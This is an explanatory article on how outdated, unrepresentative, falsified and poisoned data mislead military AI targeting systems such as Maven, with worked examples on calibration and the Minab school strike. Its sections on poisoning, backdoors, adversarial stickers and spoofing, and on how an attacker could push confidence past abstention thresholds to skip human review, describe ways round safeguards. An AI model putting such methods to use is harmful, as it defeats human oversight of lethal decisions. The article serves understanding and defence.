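# Corrupted and Adversarial Data in Military AI, and Whether a System Can Detect It

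## How military AI uses data and how the data go wrong

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to classify images, combine readings from many sensors, rank possible targets and summarise intelligence reports. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical model to many examples of an object, such as a tank, instead of writing rules for recognising it. The software depends on data both when engineers build it and each time someone uses it. Corrupted data, which misrepresent the world because of age, error, malfunction or deliberate tampering, can enter at either stage. The software may then assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

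### From a labelled photograph to a commander's screen

In an invented example, a drone films a truck carrying drinking water in a long steel tank at the edge of a town. A few minutes later, the truck appears on a commander's screen as a rocket launcher. No program has crashed, and every component has worked as designed. The false data could have entered at any of several points along the way.

Data can first go wrong in the training set, the examples from which engineers build the recogniser, months or years before the system is used. People collect overhead photographs, draw a box round each vehicle and label it as, for example, a launcher, tank or civilian truck. The US military's Maven system was trained on millions of labelled images, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* in Tom's Hardware. A tired annotator may label a water truck as a launcher,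 or the photographs may all come from one desert in one season. An outsider may also secretly add pictures with labels he has chosen. Shaza Arif, writing in 2025 for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site, lists storage and labelling points among the targets of an attack, along with sensors and communication links.

Training is the procedure that turns the examples into a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. In the common form, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes as supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts those numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's answers fall from the labels. For n photographs, training looks for the settings θ that minimise

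(1/n) × [ ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ) ]

where x is a photograph, y its label, f_θ(x) the model's answer under the settings θ, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. The truck itself appears nowhere in this expression. Its label stands in for it, and a wrong label counts for as much as a right one. Developers usually test the model before anyone relies on it, but if the test photographs come from the same collection, they probably share its faults. The finished model is also a file that somebody has to deliver, and NIST warns that a supplier can add malicious code to it.

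In the next stage, which NIST calls deployment, the model receives new, unlabelled data and returns predictions. The drone's camera turns the light from the water truck into a grid of numbers, and the model takes the grid and returns "launcher, 0.94". The figure is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. Dust on the lens, a failing sensor, a pattern painted on the truck's roof, or an intruder on the radio link between the drone and the ground can falsify the grid. The truck's position can be wrong even when the grid is accurate. If the drone gets its location from satellite navigation, an enemy transmitter can imitate the satellites' signal, which is called spoofing, and the software may then identify a vehicle correctly but place it in the wrong street.

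One camera is seldom enough to identify an object, so the next step is sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, and often stored reports, into a single estimate of what is where. The software has to match readings of the same object and then weigh them. Suppose the odds between a launcher and a water truck start out even, the drone's detection favours a launcher by nine to one, and a written report of a launcher at the same spot also favours it by nine to one. If the report came from an agent on the ground who knew nothing of the video, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. If the report's author only watched the same video, the report adds no evidence and the odds should stay at 9 to 1, or 90%. A program that cannot tell these situations apart will overstate the probability of a launcher.

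Something similar happens with real sensors. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how one platform can flood the data stream with readings from a single sensor, leading both people and computers to give that source too much weight. Mixing sources also carries risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system misled analysts into thinking the ship was carrying nuclear components for Iran. The system could draw on both intercepted signals and publicly available material.

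The fused picture reaches the commander through a decision-support system. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* defines such systems as tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) divides their work into six functions: ingesting data, generating information suited to each user, letting users build their own displays, automating steps in carrying out a decision, sharing the system's contents with other users, and connecting directly to other military systems.

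The screen now shows the water truck as a launcher on a map, includes it in a list of targets, and names the units that could hit it. The target list and the choice of units depend on more data, including where friendly units are, what ammunition they have left, and which buildings are off limits. Any of these data may be wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US Army's reports on unit supplies have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

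### The Maven Smart System

Several armed forces run systems of this sort. Ukraine's Delta merges data from drones, satellites, sensors and human sources into one operational picture, according to *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. Project Maven began at the Pentagon in 2017 as an effort to label drone imagery, and the name still covers several lines of work, including software that recognises targets automatically. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Smart System as the platform that draws on that software and many other feeds.

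US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS the number has since grown considerably. The data include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, also lists data brokers and social media as sources. Anyone can post on social media, so an outsider can influence that part of the data without access to a military network.

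Computer-vision models search live video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box. Tom's Hardware reports that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Human analysts review the labels. After that, a user can pick a target, see which weapons an algorithm recommends, and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Analysts can also use large language models to ask questions about the data in ordinary English, so a false detection can appear in a fluent written answer as well as on the map.

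*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate programs that once did this work. Using a single platform is clearly faster, but it probably gives staff fewer chances to look at a detection than they had when they carried it by hand from one program to the next.

Officially, a person decides what to strike. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the system sends target information and firing orders to artillery units only after a human has approved them.

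It is harder to know how much checking that approval involves. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at over 100,000, twice the January figure. Another credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Harper (2026) reports both figures in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The second averages about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes, but many teams work in parallel, so each target may have been checked for longer than that. The officials were also praising the system, and the total doesn't show how much any one strike relied on it. Still, IAPS lists misidentified targets among the dangers "even where a human remains formally in control".

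### Four kinds of corrupted data

UNIDIR (2021), the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used to build and test it. War makes such data hard to get. In the institute's report *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) calls the resulting failures inevitable and impossible to anticipate. That may well be true of any single failure, but there are only a few general kinds, and it is useful to distinguish them by whether someone has to cause them.

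| Kind of corrupted data | In the case of the water truck | Attacker needed? | Access the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated or mistaken records | A database still lists a rocket battery that left the town last year | No | None |
| Unrepresentative training data | The training photographs show many launchers and hardly any water trucks | No | None |
| Inputs or signals falsified during use | A false navigation signal shifts the truck's position; a forged post reports a launcher | Yes | The object, the signal or the feed, but not the model |
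| Poisoned training data | Someone has added pictures of water trucks with the label "launcher" | Yes | Part of the training data or labels, or a source from which developers collect them |

Outdated or mistaken records are the most ordinary of these. If the battery drives away and nobody updates its entry, the entry then makes a false detection seem more credible. Readings from a broken sensor belong in the same category because they are also unintentional. An army's records of its own forces can be wrong too. Probasco and colleagues point out that units with poor communications may not transmit their position or status accurately.

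Training data can be unrepresentative even when every photograph is genuine and every label correct, because the fault lies in how the data were selected. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use a distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from the air, where a model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Russia or Germany. They offer this as an illustration, not a test result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes a case from practice. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. That problem arose without an attack, but an enemy can make unrepresentative data worse by hiding equipment. Armies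 conceal their most valuable and often rarest equipment, so photographs of it will be scarce in the opponent's training set.

An attacker often needs very little access to falsify a system's inputs during use. NIST's taxonomy associates this kind of attack with control over the data that reach the finished model, and lists a variant in which the attacker only needs to be able to query the model. On a battlefield, the enemy may already have that control because he owns the vehicle that the drone is filming. According to *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, the US Army Research Laboratory has shown that stickers on vehicles can keep AI systems from identifying them as military targets. Spoofing requires a transmitter that can reach the receiver, while planting a forged report requires only a channel from which the other side collects information.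 Changing genuine data on a protected link or in a military database is harder because the attacker has to break in first.

Poisoning requires access at an earlier stage. According to NIST, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, or controls their labels; a related attack changes the model's settings directly. The attacker might be a contractor who labels images, an intruder in the storage system, or somebody who plants pictures where developers will gather them. Many people can have some access. Probasco counts at least 21 private companies that took part in developing Maven for the 18th Airborne Corps, and her interviews suggested as many as 70. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* gives a hypothetical example in which image classifiers trained on contaminated terrain data might misinterpret tactical features of a battlefield. Poisoning can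 also leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

These kinds of bad data can overlap. A forged image that deceives a drone's software may end up in an archive, and if developers later retrain the model on that archive, the falsified input becomes poisoned training data with no further effort by the attacker. A wrong label also looks the same in the file whether a tired annotator or an enemy entered it, although the enemy can choose which labels to make wrong.

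One claim is that a system without self-awareness cannot detect corrupted data, whether an old record, a lopsided training set, a forged signal or a poisoned label, because it does not know that it may be mistaken. In the case of the water truck, the model has returned "launcher, 0.94", the report in the database also identifies the truck as a launcher, and the symbol is on the map. If this claim is right, only a person can catch the error.

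## Why a system can be confident and wrong

The model calculates the 0.94 next to the word "launcher" from the same picture, and with the same settings, as the answer itself. When the settings don't suit the picture, the answer and the confidence tend to go wrong together, so the number can be high even when the answer is doubtful.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. It starts by computing a score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the scores for the water truck come out as 4 for launcher, 1 for tank and 0 for civilian truck. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formula, which for K classes is

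p_k = e^(z_k) / [ e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K) ]

where z_k is the score of class k and e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of each score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one. Here e⁴ is 54.6, e¹ is 2.7 and e⁰ is 1, for a total of 58.3. The launcher therefore gets 54.6/58.3, or about 94%, the tank just under 5% and the civilian truck just under 2%.

The probabilities have to add up to 100% even when the object belongs to no class on the list. If the drone films a combine harvester, the system still splits the whole 100% among launcher, tank and civilian truck, so the largest share is at least a third and can easily be much more. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give the launcher 94%. Low scores for every class might have been a useful sign that the object resembled nothing on the list, but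 softmax discards that information. Developers can add an "other" class, but they then need training pictures of whatever else might turn up.

Training also tends to push confidence upwards. The usual penalty for a labelled photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the label is "launcher", a probability of 94% gives a penalty of 0.066. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the probability to 99.7% and cuts the penalty to 0.003 without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by making the predictions more confident.

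### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that out of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators take n answers whose correct labels they know, sort them into M bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

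ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

The sum runs over the bins, and n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model returns 1,000 answers that fall into two bins. The first bin has 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 80% of them are right. The second has 400 answers with an average confidence of 65%, and 60% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so on average the confidence is off by 11 percentage points.

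Guo and colleagues compared a small image network of a 1990s design with a much deeper modern one on a standard collection of photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, but they say they cannot claim to have shown the cause. These were networks of 2017, and later designs may not be overconfident by the same amount.

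A model with a low ECE can still be wrong about every object of a particular type. If 940 of 1,000 detections made at 94% confidence are correct, the calibration is perfect at that level, yet the 60 errors could include every water truck in the collection. Calibration is measured over a group of answers, and the group in the test may contain few objects like the one on the screen. A model that assigned 50% to "launcher" for every vehicle would have an ECE of zero if half the vehicles were launchers, but it could not tell launchers from other vehicles.

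### When the data differ from the training data

All these measurements come from labelled examples, usually from the same collection as the training data. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, writes that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in environments consistent with their training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which distribution shift made models less accurate and their confidence less well calibrated.

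Mathematical analysis suggests that a very common type of network can become more confident as its input becomes stranger. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), simple components that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate as the input moves in any one direction.

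Because the number of regions is finite, a path that starts at some input and continues in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Within that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the rates almost always differ between classes. If the only classes are launcher and truck, their scores start equal, and the launcher's score gains 0.3 on the truck's for every unit of distance, then the gap after 10 units is 3 and softmax gives the launcher 95%. After 20 units the gap is 6 and the launcher gets 99.8%, even though the network was trained on no data near that point.

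Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any input x and any small number ε, there is a multiplier α such that the network assigns some class a probability of at least 1 − ε at the point αx. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear functions within a region. The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because increasing α makes a picture brighter and no pixel can be brighter than white, so α cannot grow indefinitely. Hein and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of a tendency already seen in practice, and report that the same technique can produce high-confidence images.

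Not all classifiers behave this way. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, an older design whose scores depend on the distance to stored examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class when an input is far from all of those examples. High confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore results from particular designs and training methods rather than from a general inability of software to detect that an input is unusual.

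### The US Air Force test

In December 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well when it received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence stood at 90%.

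Simpson blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data". The pictures were unrepresentative of the second task, though they might have been good for the first, and nothing in his account suggests that they were false or mislabeled. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator whom Defense One cites, traces such failures to training sets with too much data from one vantage point and too little from others. Collecting more data is harder for an army than for a maker of driverless cars, because Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians.

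It is one official's anecdote, with no published sample size or definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the effect of each can't be determined from the account. Still, a gap of 65 percentage points is too large to be a rounding error. In the earlier sensor-fusion example, the detection and an independent report together gave odds of 81 to 1. If the detection is really right only a quarter of the time, its odds are 1 to 3, and the combined odds fall to 3 to 1. The fusion software would then have reported a probability of nearly 99% when the correct figure was 75%.

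### Maven's accuracy

Published figures for Maven's object recognition include its accuracy but not its corresponding confidence, and they come from journalists, reviewers and officials who don't share a definition of accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an early, favourable figure from the first combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, gives a much worse figure in a review of a book on the project by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson gave figures for two other theatres in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. The most complete numbers come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026.

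| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, from December 2017 | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Philippines, after training on desert footage | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Overall figures published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Military Times |
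| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Below 30% | Military Times |

The two early results could both be true, although they look contradictory. If a scene contains 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them plus 100 rocks, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. An official can praise the system by quoting the 80%, while operators who have to check the marks will remember the 56%. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports ten false detections per square kilometre long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false marks. Even if the area contained 50 vehicles and the software found them all, fewer than 5% of its marks would be right.

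The drops in scores in the Philippines and Ukraine are plain examples of distribution shift. According to Manson, the algorithms had learned from desert footage, but in the Philippines the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow, or distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The team collected new satellite images and had the companies retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but Manson gives no final figure.

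None of these accounts gives a percentage newer than those from 2024. In the interview with The Wire China, Manson says that US forces have trained algorithms on a large collection of images of Chinese vessels since 2023, and that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt the tracking. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition on board autonomous drones has not been successful. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, is more positive. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency has improved the models to "meet or exceed" human performance at detection, classification and tracking, but gives no numbers. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports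 finding no evidence that Maven's introduction made targeting more accurate. That finding is about strikes, which also depend on people and procedures, so it doesn't settle how well the software recognises objects.

Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, argues in *Sensing the Threat* that computer vision is mature and that institutions, not the technology, are slowing its adoption by armed forces. She and those who blame the technology probably disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. She notes that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, while someone choosing a target may have to distinguish a T-72 tank from a T-90. She also notes that models trained on a fixed set of data risk going out of date quickly, and concedes that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores". An officer who sees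 a score of 0.94 may therefore have no agreed rule for what to do with it.

A system that is right 60% of the time is overconfident only if its confidence averages more than 60%. If the two matched, its users would at least know how far to rely on it. The Maven figures don't show whether they did, which is why the Air Force anecdote is still useful despite its age.

### Remedies and what they assume

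Engineers have several ways to make a system's stated confidence match its accuracy more closely, or to withhold doubtful answers. All of them use past examples to set a correction, a cut-off or some other number. They depend on future inputs resembling those examples in some respect, but an attacker can choose an input that doesn't.

Recalibration takes the least work. Its most popular form is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide every score by a constant T before applying softmax, and choose T to fit labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the launcher's probability drops from 94% to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues found the method "surprisingly effective" on most of their datasets, and it was still the main benchmark in *Expectation consistency for calibration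 of neural networks* (2023).

Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test examples all come from the same distribution. If the Air Force program had been right 90% of the time at 90% confidence on oblique views, its calibration there would have been perfect and engineers would have had nothing to correct, but the second sensor would still have produced the same failure. An attacker can create the same mismatch by repainting or covering his vehicles after the engineers have chosen T. In the straight-line example, setting T = 2 only means that an input must go twice as far to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling cannot identify such inputs.

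Another approach is to train several models, often from different random starting points, and combine their answers. If five models each have an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Disagreement among them is also a useful warning. But these benefits depend on the models making different mistakes. Five models that have all learned from the same desert photographs may fail on the same snowy field, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than five. Inputs that an attacker has altered to deceive one model often deceive similar models too. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of the five models is right only 25% of the time, as in the Air Force test, and their errors are independent, the majority on a yes-or-no question is right only about 10% of the time.

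A detector for unfamiliar inputs tests separately whether the input looks like the training data at all. The simplest version raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, a method that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes. It misses any unfamiliar input that gets high confidence. Other detectors use numbers computed inside the network to measure how far the input lies from the training examples. Hein and colleagues instead change the training by adding pictures of random noise, penalising the network for any confident answer about them, and searching around each noise picture for the nearby version with the highest confidence. Their paper reports much lower confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of photographs, with about the same error rate on the original task.

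Such detectors assume that a misleading input will be unusual in a way they measure. They might flag a near-vertical view of a missile but miss a water truck that resembles a launcher, since its picture could closely match the training photographs of launchers. An enemy who builds a good decoy is aiming for that match. Developers can lower the threshold for an alarm, but then more ordinary images will trigger it. If a detector flags 5% of ordinary images, then 10,000 of them a day produce 500 false alarms, which somebody has to review.

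A much simpler check might have helped in the Air Force case. An aircraft normally records its camera angle, so a program could have compared that angle with those in the training set and withheld the classification if they didn't match. The angle is recorded independently of the classifier, so an unusual image does not distort it.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose engineers want a 90% guarantee and have 99 labelled examples that they did not use in training. The procedure is:

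1. For each example, compute one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A large value means a bad miss.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (In general, for n examples and an error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
3. For a new picture, include every class for which one minus its probability is no larger than the cut-off.

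If the cut-off is 0.96, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 4%. In the running example, those classes are launcher and tank. The commander sees that the software has not ruled out a tank, which is more informative than the 94% alone. But the set still omits the correct class, civilian truck, which has a probability of just under 2%.

The guarantee allows for that, because it limits such misses to 10% only on average, and the rate for water trucks alone could be higher. It also requires the new picture and the 99 examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. A random picture from the same collection meets this requirement, but one prepared by an enemy does not, because he chose it for its effect and the 99 examples were not chosen that way. The calculation still returns a set labelled "90%", but the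 percentage no longer means anything. Some versions of the method handle data that drift over time, but they need either some knowledge of the drift or new correct labels, which can be slow to arrive in a war.

The last option is to abstain, which means withholding an answer and passing the case to a person. A sensible threshold weighs the harm of a wrong answer, C, against the burden of a human check, R. Answering is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × C is less than R, or equivalently when the confidence p is above 1 − R/C. If a mistaken identification is 100 times as bad as a check, the threshold is 99%, and the system sends "launcher, 0.94" to an analyst. This seems a good rule for a targeting system.

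Referring low-confidence answers to analysts works only if the system's stated confidence is roughly right. A threshold of 80% would have let through a typical answer in the Air Force test, where confidence was 90% and accuracy was 25%. An attacker who can push confidence above the threshold can avoid referral, and one who can push it below the threshold for thousands of harmless objects can overwhelm the analysts. The second attack may be easier because it only requires making objects look odd.

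### Language models

Large language models can indicate confidence in two ways. One is through the probabilities that softmax assigns to each possible next word or word fragment as the model generates text. These probabilities apply to wording, so "a launcher is parked by the road" and "there is a launcher at the roadside" divide the probability between them even though they make the same claim. A low probability for either sentence therefore doesn't necessarily mean much doubt about the launcher. The model can also write "I am 90% confident", but that statement is more output text, and it is accurate only if training has made such statements match the facts. Even then, it may not reflect anything about the model's internal state.

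In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests encourage language models to guess when unsure. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t at 90%, an error loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This builds the abstention rule into the marking scheme, which would encourage models to abstain when unsure on questions like those in the test, but could not ensure that they do so when given a forged intelligence report.

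Readers also misjudge how accurate a system's answers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap. The participants were answering multiple-choice and short-answer questions, not reading intelligence summaries under time pressure, but there is little reason to expect fluent prose to mislead staff officers less.

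In the podcast with Bateman and Manson, Manson says that users can have a language model check its own answer before showing it, and that much depends on how far the US military builds in such guardrails. A second pass may catch a reasoning error or a summary that departs from its source. But if the source is a database entry that still places a rocket battery in a town it left last year, both passes use the same entry, and the second will probably confirm the first.

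## Wrong information without an attacker

The rocket battery that has left town but remains in the database is an invented example. On 28 February 2026, the US military acted on a real outdated entry and hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people. That spring, it also nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and nobody checked the answer until aircraft were in the air. No one has reported tampering in either case.

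### The school in Minab

On the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school was in session, and at least two strikes hit it directly, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview with Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence. NPR has since confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

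Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175. The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who gave a final figure of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician at a nearby clinic, and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Drop Site News reports the same total and the same numbers of children and teachers, so the two counts may share a source. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

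The higher death tolls seem to be older. In March, Military Times cited UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives a toll of 175, including 168 schoolgirls, alongside the Iranian authorities' announcement of the attack. That breakdown seems inconsistent with the prosecutor's, in which most of the dead pupils were boys.

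### How the record stayed wrong

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the same compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, Military Times reports. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express' summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

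In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays these findings from the Los Angeles Times. In February 2026 the entry still described an IRGC facility.

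That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, The Decoder reports. An analyst could therefore see the school and record it without changing the target record, which someone would have had to correct by hand.

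US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated DIA intelligence, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings who spoke to CNN. CNN's sources also said that commanders set aside alerts that records were old. Central Command approved the operation, and officials reportedly expected Maven, the platform that combined the intelligence for planners, to catch contradictions.

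US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the operations against Iran, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting.

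The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which dates them to about 2019. By Amnesty's estimate, the wall had already stood for roughly three to six years by then, and the analyst noticed the changes that same year. If these dates are right, even the old images should have shown the wall, so their age alone doesn't explain the error. Either nobody compared the images with the entry, or somebody did and saw what the entry had led them to expect. Newer images would have helped only if someone had used them to question the label.

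### What an old record is worth

The Minab entry was not unusually old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times findings that The Decoder relays. The number of such entries that are wrong depends on how often places change. If a fraction r of sites changes use each year and nobody updates the database, the share of wrong entries after t years is

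w = 1 − (1 − r)^t

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sites change use each year. About 7% of the entries are wrong after seven years, nearly 10% after ten, and about 18% after twenty. A list of 1,000 targets drawn from seven-year-old entries would include about 70 mislabeled sites. Most might be empty buildings or warehouses, but the entries would not show which were schools.

By the same arithmetic, an alert based only on age would flag all 1,000 entries, though about 930 of them would still be correct. Officers who had looked into a few dozen such alerts and found nothing wrong might well start to ignore them, especially on the eve of a large attack. This could help to explain the behaviour that CNN's sources described, though it wouldn't excuse it. An alert that included a reason, such as a new wall or another analyst's mention of a school, would be much harder to dismiss. To produce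 one, the software would need a second piece of information about the site in addition to the entry's date.

A force could still use an entry's age to decide when to recheck it. At a change rate of 1% a year, an entry is 99% likely to be right after one year and 93% likely after seven. A force that wanted 99% certainty about a building's use would have to recheck every entry annually or before a strike. The real rate surely varies between places. A naval pier rarely becomes a school, but a building at the edge of a compound, with a road on its far side, could easily change hands.

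The reported hope that Maven would catch contradictions faces a similar difficulty, because software can detect a contradiction only between statements it can compare. If Maven received the database entry but not the analyst's note, it had only one statement about the building's use. Satellite images might have supplied a second, but a program built to mark vehicles and missile launchers does not necessarily recognise a playground. It would also need an instruction to compare what it found with the label in the database. Published accounts do not establish which images of the site Maven held.

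### The dispute over the cause

Within about three weeks of the strike, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. They pointed to stale data that people had curated and fed to Maven. Military Times presents their account as support for the view of Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, that the missile had almost certainly flown to coordinates somebody had supplied. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike.

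CNN's sources placed the failure later in the process, with commanders who had been warned about old records. Bloomberg's account came after Semafor's and drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon investigation. According to The New Indian Express, the failures Bloomberg lists include outdated intelligence, the wrong classification of the site, a compressed timetable and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Fakti.bg, also citing Bloomberg, adds that the decision to launch a large-scale air attack left less time to finalise targets, and that there were fewer resources for protecting civilians.

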